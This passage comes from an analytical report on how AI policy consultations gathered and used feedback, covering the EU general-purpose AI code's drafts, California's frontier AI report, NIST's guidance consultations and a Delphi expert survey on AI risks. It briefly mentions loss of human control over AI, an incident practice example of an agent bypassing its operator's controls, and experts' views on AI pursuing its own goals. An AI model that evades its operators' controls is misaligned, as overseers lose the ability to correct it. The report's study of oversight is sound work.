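| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
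|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named systemic risks | Six | Five | Four | The same four |
| Outside assessment before release | Independent experts take part; who qualifies is left open | Only for risks that may be new, or that the provider lacks the expertise to assess | Always, unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Always, unless the model is "similarly safe" to a compliant one or no qualified evaluator can be found |
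| Number and detail of commitments | Measures and sub-measures, with open questions | 21 commitments, with sample numerical targets | 18 commitments, no targets | 12 commitments, no targets |
| Copyright | Three measures, with sub-measures | 11 measures | Six measures | Five measures |

The drafters explained many of the changes to the safety provisions in short boxes beside the text. These boxes are the best public evidence of why the code changed, but in them the drafters usually credit "stakeholder feedback" or "some respondents" without saying who. The drafters may also have had reasons they did not publish. The boxes show what the drafters were told and how they justified their response, but not whether the arguments persuaded them.

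#### The list of systemic risks

The first draft named six kinds of systemic risk: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the drafters made automated research an example under loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". They said their main change was to publish the considerations they had used to choose the risks, such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The box does not name anyone who asked for the merger.

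The AI Office pointed out in a note added to the second draft that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those who never sign the code, and that the list might therefore belong in official guidelines. This was a legal point that evidence from respondents could not have settled.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from its main list of risks. The drafters said they wanted to concentrate on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other laws, including the EU's data protection law, dealt with them better. One of the few changes with a simple explanation was that they restored the name "loss of control", because respondents had found it clearer.

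A second change made the removal matter more. The second draft required a signatory to define levels of severity, or "tiers", for every systemic risk it identified, including a level it would regard as unacceptable. In the third draft, the drafters made tiers compulsory only for the risks on the main list, citing feedback that tiers did not suit some of the others. Discrimination was now one of several risks that a signatory could choose to consider. If it did, it still had to set criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable, but no longer had to define tiers. Anyone reading the two change notes separately could easily miss the combined effect.

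The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, complained that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks and considerably weakened the safeguards since the first draft. The final text kept the same four named risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires signatories to follow a structured process to look for others.

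#### Outside assessment of models

The drafters recorded the disagreement over outside assessment more fully than any other. In the first draft, they provided for independent experts to help evaluate models before and after release, and asked participants who should count as a suitable evaluator.

Some respondents wanted stricter rules than the first draft contained, and others wanted outside assessment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified assessors, that assessment could be unnecessary and burdensome, and that the measure could become a system of official approval before release. Other respondents insisted on compulsory outside testing. All sides wanted to know what would qualify an assessor.

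In the second draft the drafters tried to meet each of these concerns:

- A provider needed an outside assessor only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment itself.
- If it made a good-faith search and found nobody qualified, it could assess the model internally and explain why.
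- Assessors needed expertise in the risk concerned, adequate security and sufficient independence from the provider.
- The provider had to include the assessor's findings in its report to the AI Office, but could disagree with them and say so.

The last of these addressed the worry about official approval, because the report was due only when the model was released and an assessor could not stop the release. In a second article, CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Caroli called this probably the most notable change in industry's favour. She noted that organisations focused on long-term risks from AI still wanted the requirement to be mandatory.

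The third draft went some way back towards them. It required signatories to obtain an independent assessment before release unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". Outside assessment became the normal case, and the provider had to justify an exception. The drafters also defined independence more tightly, ruling out any assessor with financial, operational or management ties to the provider. The Ada Lovelace Institute, otherwise critical of this draft, welcomed that providers would find it harder to excuse themselves from assessment.

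The final text kept outside assessment as the default and restored the exception for providers who cannot find an assessor. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the two exemptions. A provider can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, partly by comparing benchmark results, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

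The requirement weakened in the second draft and recovered in the third. The second draft alone would suggest that industry had won, while a comparison of only the second and third would suggest the opposite. Neither change shows that anyone revised their view of how well companies can test their own models. The drafters described the second version as a way to address competing concerns, which sounds more like a compromise than a finding.

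Assessment after release was much less contentious. Few respondents objected to it in the first draft, and the drafters added detail in the second, including a promise by companies not to take legal action against outside researchers who tested models in good faith.

#### The number and detail of the commitments

The first draft was a sketch full of questions. The second was twice as long, by Caroli's account, and contained 21 commitments. It also introduced key performance indicators, which were numerical targets for checking whether a signatory was keeping its promises. For the most serious risks, it suggested that 80% of a company's evaluations should be state of the art. Another target was for engineers' hours on elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do during a test) to reach 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project.

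The drafters labelled these indicators preliminary and asked for comments. In the third draft they dropped all of them and told participants not to expect any in the final code. They said the aim was a simpler structure with "sharpened" reporting commitments instead, and did not attribute the decision to any group. The number of commitments fell to 18, two for all providers and 16 for those with systemic-risk models. The final text has 12: one on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security.

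The number of commitments is a poor measure of a draft's strictness, because the drafters often merged them. Changes in wording can also mislead. Caroli read the second draft's change from "signatories will" to "signatories commit to" as a gesture towards industry, but in the third draft the detailed copyright measures use "will" again, and many of the safety measures use "shall". A single draft could also loosen some requirements and tighten others. The second draft was less strict about outside assessment than the first, but under it companies would review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year.

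Three smaller changes show the kinds of reason that the drafters gave:

- **A side effect.** Under the first draft, a company's report to the AI Office had to match the documents it had used internally when deciding whether to release a model. Some respondents called this burdensome and said it could also do harm, because legal departments might insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff began it. The drafters removed the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision.
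- **A limit on what anyone can forecast.** The second draft asked companies to estimate when their models would reach each risk tier. Respondents said that outcomes such as widespread economic damage were harder to predict than capabilities. The third draft asked only for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and allowed companies to produce them jointly.
- **The limits of the law.** The second draft required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive details removed. The third required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The drafters said this fitted the AI Act better, while acknowledging that publication was already common in the industry.

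To an outside observer, the forecasting change looks most like learning. Respondents made a claim that evidence could test, and the drafters altered the measure to fit it. But the new version was also less work for providers, so a drafter who thought the claim was weak might have accepted it anyway. The publication change is easier to interpret, because people only had to believe that the Act did not support a general duty to publish, not that publishing was a bad idea.

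In the second draft, the drafters stated their assumption that only a few companies would have systemic-risk models, and said they might have to rewrite the code if this proved wrong. In the third draft, they reported that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm the assumption. This let participants see what a major part of the design depended on and what might lead the drafters to change it, and other organisers could easily do the same.

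#### Copyright

On copyright, a different group of participants opposed the model providers. Authors, publishers, musicians and film companies wanted the code to help them enforce their rights. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer) unless the owner has reserved that right. Much of the argument was about how far a developer must go to find and respect such reservations.

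According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024), the first draft had three measures, each with several sub-measures. They included a ban on collecting data from piracy websites. The second draft had 11 measures. Signatories were to publish a summary of their copyright policy, check the legal status of datasets they got from others, and make sure they had lawful access to what they copied. They were also to make best efforts to avoid "overfitting", which here meant training a model so closely on particular works that it could reproduce them.

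The third draft had six. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, introduced the copyright section with a note matching each old measure to its replacement. All 11 had a successor, so the fall from 11 to six came from merging. The real changes were in the wording:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of copyright policy | Publish it | Encouraged to publish it |
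| Piracy sites | Exclude those that are "widely known" | Exclude those that courts or public authorities in the EU and its close partners have recognised |
| Access to works | Make reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access | Do not get round paywalls and similar barriers |
| Datasets collected by others | Seek assurances about copyright and check that they are plausible | Try to find out whether the collector obeyed robots.txt, the file that tells web crawlers what to leave alone |
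| Copying in outputs | Make best efforts to prevent overfitting | Make reasonable efforts to stop a model memorising works so far that it repeatedly infringes copyright |

Peukert and Castets-Renard said that they had kept the core of the earlier drafts in a simpler and clearer form. Their note helps readers follow the changes but does not explain why a duty to publish became an encouragement. The new measure also avoids the word "overfitting". Large providers had objected that the term was too vague and that a model needs some overfitting to work properly, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The objection is partly a technical claim, on which engineers could have given evidence, and partly a complaint about legal risk. The published texts do not show which part the drafters accepted.

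A coalition of rightsholders declared in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft* that the text undermined the AI Act and broke EU law, and that they could not support it. The Swedish rights organisation Rättighetsalliansen, in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, objected most to the measure on piracy. It argued that because courts are slow and pirate sites numerous, developers could take almost any book or film from sites that no court had yet ruled on. This is a fair criticism of what signatories promise, but it overstates what the code permits. The third draft says it does not affect copyright law, so illegal copying remains illegal whether or not the site is on an official list.

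People with quite different interests agreed that the copyright chapter had become weaker. In *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025), Communia welcomed improvements for developers of open-source models but found that the drafters had made the chapter less ambitious. The law firm Slaughter and May was less concerned. In *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, it thought most of the core elements remained, though some indicators were gone.

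The final chapter has five measures because the drafters removed the one on datasets collected by others. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry saw this lack of safeguards as a weakness. On outputs, however, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) requires signatories to put technical safeguards in place against infringing copies of training material, and drops the earlier condition that the model must infringe "repeatedly". Rightsholders lost one protection and gained some ground on another, which could reflect a trade or two separate decisions, each made on its merits.

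### How much companies were already doing

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares the code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies. Stelling and colleagues broke the draft's 16 safety commitments into individual measures and looked for anything similar in documents such as safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and the reports companies publish with new models. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

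This suggests that much of the code set out what leading companies had already said they would do. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly said that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and their voluntary promises under international agreements. The drafters themselves listed industry best practice and international approaches among their sources.

The comparison does not show who copied whom. Drafters may have borrowed from a company's framework, but drafters and companies had also read the same international commitments and research. A relevant passage does not prove that a company does what the measure requires, since the company might, for example, promise only to "consider" outside testing. Stelling and colleagues said that they were not judging compliance.

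If five companies had already publicly committed to something like a measure, their acceptance of it is little evidence that they learned anything from the consultation. Any evidence that they did would have to come from the measures that went beyond earlier practice. Companies with weaker policies are a better place to look for learning, as are officials and campaigners, who may have learned a good deal about methods that engineers already took for granted.

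It also weakens the common industry complaint that the safety measures were unworkable, at least where several competitors had made similar promises. But a voluntary promise is easier to accept than one a regulator can check, and a company can reasonably object to being held to a practice it follows now but might want to drop later. As the change on publication shows, the drafters also sometimes asked for less than the industry norm because they thought the law would not support more.

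### Who signed and who refused

After the third draft, many large providers indicated that they would not sign, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog. They argued that the code should explain the AI Act and not add to it. Most of the largest providers eventually signed. By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had said they would sign, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Amazon and IBM were also among the first signatories.

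Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company refused to sign because the code created legal uncertainty for developers and some of its measures went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter but said the rest was harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. Google signed all three chapters but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, especially if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Anthropic was more enthusiastic and said the code advanced principles the company had long supported.

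A threat not to sign was therefore a weak guide to what a company would do. Perhaps the late changes satisfied the doubters. They may also have decided that signing was the simplest way to satisfy the regulator, since a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does. The Commission could also write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, which gave it more leverage. A company could have signed for any of these reasons without changing its view of the risks.

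The drafters had split the code into separate documents by the third draft, and the European Commission (2025) published the final version as three chapters. A company that objected to the copyright rules, such as xAI, could therefore reject them and still commit to the safety rules. If the code had been a single text, it might have refused everything. The disadvantage is that companies can pick the parts they like, which undoes any compromise that depended on their accepting the whole code.

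The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models only in 2026, after the code was signed, and gains it for models already on the market in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### The second code: marking AI-generated content

In November 2025, the AI Office began work on a second code, for the AI Act's requirements that companies mark content made by AI and label deepfakes. It again appointed independent chairs and issued a public call for participants. This time it set up two working groups instead of four, one for companies that build generative AI systems and one for those that use them to publish content.

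The drafters published a first version on 17 December 2025, a second in March 2026 and the final text in mid-2026. Participants had 37 days, until 23 January, to comment on the first version, compared with 14 days for the first draft of the earlier code, though the holidays again took up part of the time. Participants had more time to read each text, but there was one fewer public draft in which to see how the drafters had responded.

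The first draft required companies to combine several techniques for marking content. The second still required watermarks and information embedded in the file, but made fingerprinting and logging optional. Fingerprinting lets a company recognise its own output later, and logging keeps a record of what a system has produced. The list of requirements became shorter from one draft to the next, as the list of indicators had in the first code. Drafters may deliberately start with a demanding list, since an early draft that asks for too much will draw out objections that a cautious one would not.

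The longer comment period and simpler structure deal with real complaints about the first code, but the basic arrangement stayed the same. People applied to take part and commented on drafts, and the chairs made the decisions. The subject was also narrower, so the code needed fewer groups and drafts whatever the organiser had learned. Better evidence of learning would be a published review of the first process in which the AI Office said what had gone wrong and what it would change.

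## Answering written comments: California and NIST

The chairs of the EU code met participants in every round, so respondents had some chance of hearing what had happened to their comments. Many drafters receive comments only by letter, email or online form, and their published reply may be the only place where respondents can find this out.

### From letters to decisions

One submission can contain a dozen separate points, so staff have to split it up before sorting the points by clause. They should also group points that make the same argument and record who made each one. A complaint that a clause is vague belongs in a different group from a complaint that it is expensive, even if both come from the same paragraph.

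Staff also need to separate requests for clarification from objections. In the invented example, a small firm that asks what counts as a "substantial" change of tools wants a clarification, and a good definition will satisfy it. A firm that thinks repeat tests cost more than they are worth understands the rule and disagrees with it. Adding a sentence of explanation doesn't answer that objection, though staff may be tempted to treat it as a misunderstanding and mark the comment as dealt with.

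Once the drafters have decided each point, they need to explain their decisions. A useful published response gives the argument, the kinds of respondent who made it, the decision, the reason, and the place where the text changed. This matters most for rejected arguments, because readers can find accepted changes by comparing two drafts but can't find the arguments that were rejected.

### The California report

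In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to report on how the state should govern generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offers lawmakers non-binding principles and includes a chapter on the feedback the working group received. The group put a draft online on 18 March 2025, accepted comments for three weeks and published the final version on 17 June. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions.

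The feedback form had five broad, optional questions. One was about how to use frontier AI to benefit Californians. None was about a particular choice in the draft, although respondents could refer to its sections. This may be why so many comments were about matters the authors considered outside their task, such as training workers and funding research.

The authors sorted the feedback into requests for clarity, criticisms of the content, and topics outside the report's scope. The requests for clarity were fairly basic. Some respondents were confused by the idea of evidence-based policy or by overlapping terms such as "frontier AI" and "foundation models", and others were unsure what the governor had asked the group to do. The criticisms went further:

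| Part of the report | Main criticisms | Changes the authors reported | Requests missing from the list of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical cases | AI companies take more voluntary safety measures than tobacco and fossil fuel companies did; the cases show mostly policy successes | More on rewards and deterrents for companies, and on state and federal roles | Cases of policy failure |
| Transparency | Disclosure should serve a clear purpose; the draft needed more on costs, confidential disclosure, whistleblowers and the shortage of mature outside evaluation | More emphasis on purposeful disclosure; whistleblowers who are not employees; possible free-speech challenges to disclosure rules | Costs and confidential disclosure |
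| Reporting of harmful events | No precise definitions of terms such as "incident" and "harm"; no detailed procedure; practical difficulties and costs | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition; a mention of reporting fatigue | Precise definitions and a detailed procedure |
| Which developers the rules cover | Thresholds must be able to change; respondents disagreed about compute thresholds | Stronger criticism of relying on compute alone; more on updating | Red lines, which some respondents had raised |

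The authors did not publish a list of the changes they refused to make, so the last column comes from comparing their two lists. They wrote that they disagreed with many of the criticisms, but not which ones or why. The omissions are therefore only a rough guide to what they declined to change. The final text does show what they decided about definitions. It advises policymakers to define reportable events clearly and leaves most of the defining to them.

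They gave a clearer reason for setting aside the out-of-scope topics, citing their reading of the governor's request. Even so, the final report partly addresses one of those topics, open and closed models, which many respondents had written about. Its section on transparency has a stronger discussion of openness.

The change on purposeful disclosure is the easiest to trace because the request and the revision use almost the same words. The free-speech point is harder to explain, since none of the summarised criticisms mentions it. It might have come from one of the law professors among the 24 experts who reviewed the draft, or from a company that expected to fight a disclosure law in court. The authors attributed the revisions collectively to further review, feedback and rapid change in the field, so a reader cannot tell which of these prompted any particular revision.

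#### What anonymity hides

The form promised that the group would neither publish individual responses nor attribute them, and the authors kept that promise. They described the feedback with words such as "some", "several" and "many". They also left out supportive comments for brevity, so readers cannot weigh the criticism of a section against the support for it.

The missing names matter most where respondents had money at stake. The claim that AI companies behave better than tobacco companies did would be more credible from an independent historian than from an AI company. Names also matter in the dispute over compute thresholds, which determine who has to comply. Without them, readers cannot check whether several similar comments came from one company and its trade associations, whether the authors summarised an argument fairly, or whether the changes favoured one sector. The sector figures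 are also imprecise. If each of the three sectors sent at least a quarter of the submissions, industry could have sent anything from a quarter to a half.

Some respondents published their own submissions, which allows a partial check. Confidentiality is also defensible, since an engineer may not want an employer to see criticism of its safety testing. But the form asked respondents for their sector, and reporting how companies' views differed from academics' could have provided most of the benefit of attribution without exposing anyone.

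The named reviewers of the California draft are a separate group from the commenters. They include Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired a group on the EU code. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair on the code, helped to write the California draft. Bengio and Reuel may have carried lessons between the two processes, but the report does not record what any reviewer said.

### NIST's unfinished guidelines on misuse

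NIST has run several consultations on AI since 2024, with different rules about what the public can see. Their state in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Consultation | Comments | What changed | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1) | More than 70 experts on the first draft; no figure for the second | New appendices and wider coverage | Second draft, January 2025 |
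| Zero draft on documentation | No figure | An outline became a full draft | First full draft, July 2026 |
| Zero draft on testing and evaluation | No figure | No full draft by July 2026 | Outline |
| Security of AI agents | More than 930, of which over 80 were substantive by one count | There was no draft to revise | Summary of responses, May 2026 |
| Benchmark evaluations (AI 800-2) | No figure | No second version | First draft, January 2026 |
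| Attacks on AI agents (SP 2400-102) | Open until 18 December 2026 | Too early | First draft, November 2026 |
| Evaluating "uplift" (SP 2400-801) | Open until 22 February 2027 | Too early | First draft, November 2026 |

None of the drafts appears to have been finalized. That is unsurprising for the newest ones, but AI 800-1 is more than two years old.

NIST's guidance on misuse risk covers "dual-use" models, which can help people do serious harm as well as useful work. The first draft came out in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes in the second draft. The drafters added an appendix on measuring misuse risk, one on chemical and biological risks and one on cybersecurity. They put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it.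 They also adapted the guidance for developers of open models and added material for other firms in the supply chain.

All of these are additions or clarifications, and the announcement mentions no request that NIST refused. Some of the original letters show what else commenters wanted. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for an incident reporting system and for attention to networks of AI systems, where misuse of one can spread to others. Neither is among NIST's key updates. The draft may still address them, but the Center could not learn from the announcement whether NIST had rejected its ideas or why.

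SIIA, a software industry association, wanted NIST to acknowledge how poorly anyone can measure misuse risk, and to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance. NIST's new appendix on measurement addresses the same problem differently. Perhaps the drafters decided that more guidance was better than a label.

Other respondents were happier. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines. These statements are weak evidence of influence, because advocacy groups like to show their supporters results and several respondents may have asked for the same changes.

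The second draft then stalled. NIST's notice inviting comments had presented the draft as a response to an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded five days after the draft appeared. The consultation stayed open until 15 March. The change of administration is the obvious explanation for the stall, though NIST does not seem to have given a reason.

Outsiders can spot this failure. The comment deadline has passed, but NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, still lists AI 800-1 as a second public draft. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) describes a later NIST request that pointed respondents to AI 800-1 as existing guidance. A developer might therefore follow the draft even though NIST never answered the last round of objections to it. If an agency no longer intends to finish a draft, it should withdraw it or mark it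 as inactive, and publish what it learned from the comments.

### Zero drafts and a refusal with reasons

In March 2025, NIST announced its zero drafts, the early texts it prepares for formal committees. The agency proposes topics, asks which matter most, publishes an outline, turns it into a full draft and revises the draft in further rounds. NIST proposed four topics and chose two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing and evaluation of AI.

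The documentation draft contains the best reply to an objection in any of these consultations. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center had asked NIST, at the outline stage, for clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems, meaning the model and everything built around it, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, left systems out. They explained that practice at that level was less mature, that a standard would have little literature to build on, and that they had found no principled way to include some of the surrounding parts and exclude others. They invited anyone who disagreed to propose a workable boundary.

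A respondent can use that answer because it identifies what might change the drafters' minds. It does not mention the Center or how many others had asked for the same thing, though NIST makes submissions part of the public record. The decision is debatable because much of what keeps a frontier model from helping a criminal may be in the filters around it, and a description of the model alone would omit those filters.

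The project was meant to speed up standards as well as widen participation, and it is too early to tell whether it has made them faster. The first full draft took 16 months from the announcement, almost as long as ISO's quickest standards take to complete, but a thorough draft may save the committee time later. According to NIST, the draft on testing and evaluation was still at the outline stage at the end of July 2026, more than ten months after comments on the outline were due.

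Respondents also have to persuade a second body after NIST. NIST plans to send the documentation draft to the committee that represents the US in ISO's work on AI, where the agency will be one of many participants, and does not expect to maintain the document after that. The committee could still reject a point that a campaign group had persuaded NIST to accept.

### Counting 930 comments

In January 2026 NIST asked for information about the security of AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending emails or changing files. When the request closed in March, Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 comments, citing the public file of submissions. Wallsten and Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, counted just over 80 "substantive" ones.

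The gap does not prove that anyone organised a mass campaign. The rest may have included short letters from individuals that Wallsten and Lam did not think worth listing, as well as duplicates. Whoever runs a consultation should publish both figures and explain how staff counted. Readers given only the larger figure would overestimate how much evidence came in, and with only the smaller one they would not know how many people wrote.

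NIST asked people to submit only once, which deals with accidental duplicates. Coordinated comments are harder to handle, especially now that one person can use AI to produce hundreds of differently worded letters that make the same point. In their zero draft, Amironesei and Dunietz asked respondents to disclose any use of AI assistants and to concentrate on real-world experience that an assistant could not easily supply. Honest respondents can learn from this request what the drafters need, though dishonest ones will ignore it.

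A mass campaign usually appears in the public record as repeated wording, a burst of submissions on the same day, or many letters making the same unusual argument. Staff can treat these submissions as one argument with many supporters. They should not discard them, because the number of people who care about a question can matter when it is about values, though it matters much less when the question is whether a security measure works.

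An important point can also come from only one respondent. Wallsten and Lam found that just one organisation, ACT | The App Association, directly raised the danger that guidance designed for the largest companies could shut out small developers. A summary that ranked arguments by popularity would have put this concern last, but Wallsten and Lam thought it deserved attention.

NIST published its own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), about two months after the request closed. It reported wide agreement that agents bring new threats, and that established cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting. Wallsten and Lam reached much the same conclusion, and found that the most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks. They could check the comments themselves because NIST had promised to post all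 relevant ones without redaction, but nobody can do this for the California report.

The summary shows that NIST's staff read and organised the comments. There was no draft to revise, so any effect of the comments would have to appear in later guidance.

### When the comments stay private

NIST does not always publish comments. In 2024 it listed the comments on its plan for global engagement on AI standards by submitter and date. But when it gave people 60 days to comment by email on AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft on testing language models with automated benchmarks, NIST said in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it did not plan to publish the feedback, although it might have to disclose it.

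One comment is public because the Princeton University researchers who wrote it posted it themselves. They argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. If a final version adopts the idea, readers will be able to see that someone had proposed it, but not how many others did or who opposed it.

NIST has also completed some guidance with input from a narrower group. In October 2026, it and two other US agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, such as an agent bypassing its operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May and that members of one task group in its consortium gave feedback. This process was faster than the one for AI 800-1, but a task group's discussions are harder for outsiders to check than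 a public docket.

The two drafts from November 2026 are still open for comment. One is NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI agents and defences against them. The other, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about measuring how much a model improves people's ability to do something. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order directs agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Respondents can make their influence traceable by posting their own comments, as the Princeton researchers did, and keeping a copy of the draft they commented on.

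## Asking experts in structured rounds

People who respond to a public consultation rarely answer the same question again after reading everyone else's replies, so the drafters cannot compare their answers before and after. In a Delphi study, the organisers choose a panel of experts, ask them the same questions, show them how the group answered, and then ask again.

### How a Delphi study works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, according to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for medical researchers. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* lists the method's four main features as anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the answers. The drafters of a standard could use it to ask experts how many days a company should have to report a serious accident. The experts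 would answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again.

1. Each expert answers privately and gives a reason.
2. The organisers work out the median (the middle answer) and the spread, and take the names off the reasons.
3. They send this summary to every expert, usually with the expert's own earlier answer, and invite changes.
4. They repeat the process for a set number of rounds, or until the answers stop moving.

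Organisers keep the panel anonymous so that nobody defers to a famous professor or the loudest panellist. Anonymity should also make it easier for panellists to change their minds, since the others can't see who did.

Panellists never talk to each other, so the feedback takes the place of discussion. They see each other's arguments only through the organisers, who have a good deal of power over how those arguments are presented. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* describes the usual forms of feedback. Some organisers send only figures or graphs, while others add written comments, either all of them or just those from people whose ratings were far from the group's. A panellist who sees only the median learns the majority's position without being given a reason to adopt it.

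*The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* warns that panellists may move towards the majority even when they are anonymous, and may lean too heavily on the results of early rounds. Critics have also complained that the method forces consensus and gives panellists no room to explain their views. In response, *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation* did not seek consensus and asked its panellists to say more about why they disagreed.

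### A panel of 272 on AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted experts in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair of the EU code, was on the panel. Only nine panellists said they worked for a frontier AI company.

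The survey covered 24 risks, from fraud to loss of human control over AI. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. To rate severity, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels. The top level, "catastrophic", meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it.

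On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody did anything extra. Five risks, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts. The panel put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on "governance actors", which include standards bodies.

Drafters could reasonably use these results to decide which risks to look at first, but the probabilities are less reliable. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

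Between rounds, the panel saw histograms of the ratings, the written reasons without names, and AI-written summaries of those reasons. The summary on AI pursuing its own goals began with the views of experts who expected substantial or severe harm, and left the views of those who doubted that AI has goals until near the end. Panellists could open the original comments underneath, but busy panellists may read only the summary. Organisers could at least vary which side comes first.

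Some panellists clearly read the comments. One complained that other experts had overlooked how often users provoke a model into producing toxic content, and another dismissed an argument about training data as wishful thinking. Both engaged with other experts' views but held firmly to their own. A third asked for a new category to cover people whom a bank turns down for a loan because of a biased system, although the survey already had one, "affected stakeholders". Misunderstandings like this are useful to the organisers, who can reword the definition before the next round.

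Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved between rounds in the paper or in the supplement's account of their methods. They describe how much the panel agreed, but it may have agreed just as much in September. Their data are public, so someone else could calculate the movement if the files link each person's answers across the rounds.

Even then, unchanged answers would be hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each panellist's earlier answers to save time, so a panellist who left an answer unchanged may have considered the feedback and kept their view, or may have just scrolled past.

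### Working through a consensus rule

Saeri and colleagues considered the panel to agree about vulnerability or responsibility when at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They did not apply this rule to severity because they wanted to preserve each expert's uncertainty.

Suppose 50 experts rate, from 1 to 5, how important it is to repeat a test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's tools change. The rule requires 45 of them to be within one point of the median and at least 31 to be on it. Here are three ways the ratings might turn out:

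| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose 5 | 32 | 28 | 14 |
| Experts who chose 4 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Experts who chose 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Experts who chose 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Within one point of the median | 46 (92%) | 46 (92%) | 48 (96%) |
| On the median | 32 (64%) | 28 (56%) | 20 (40%) |
| Consensus? | Yes | No | No |

Panel C shows why the rule needs its second condition. Nearly all the experts are within one point of the median, but they are spread over three answers.

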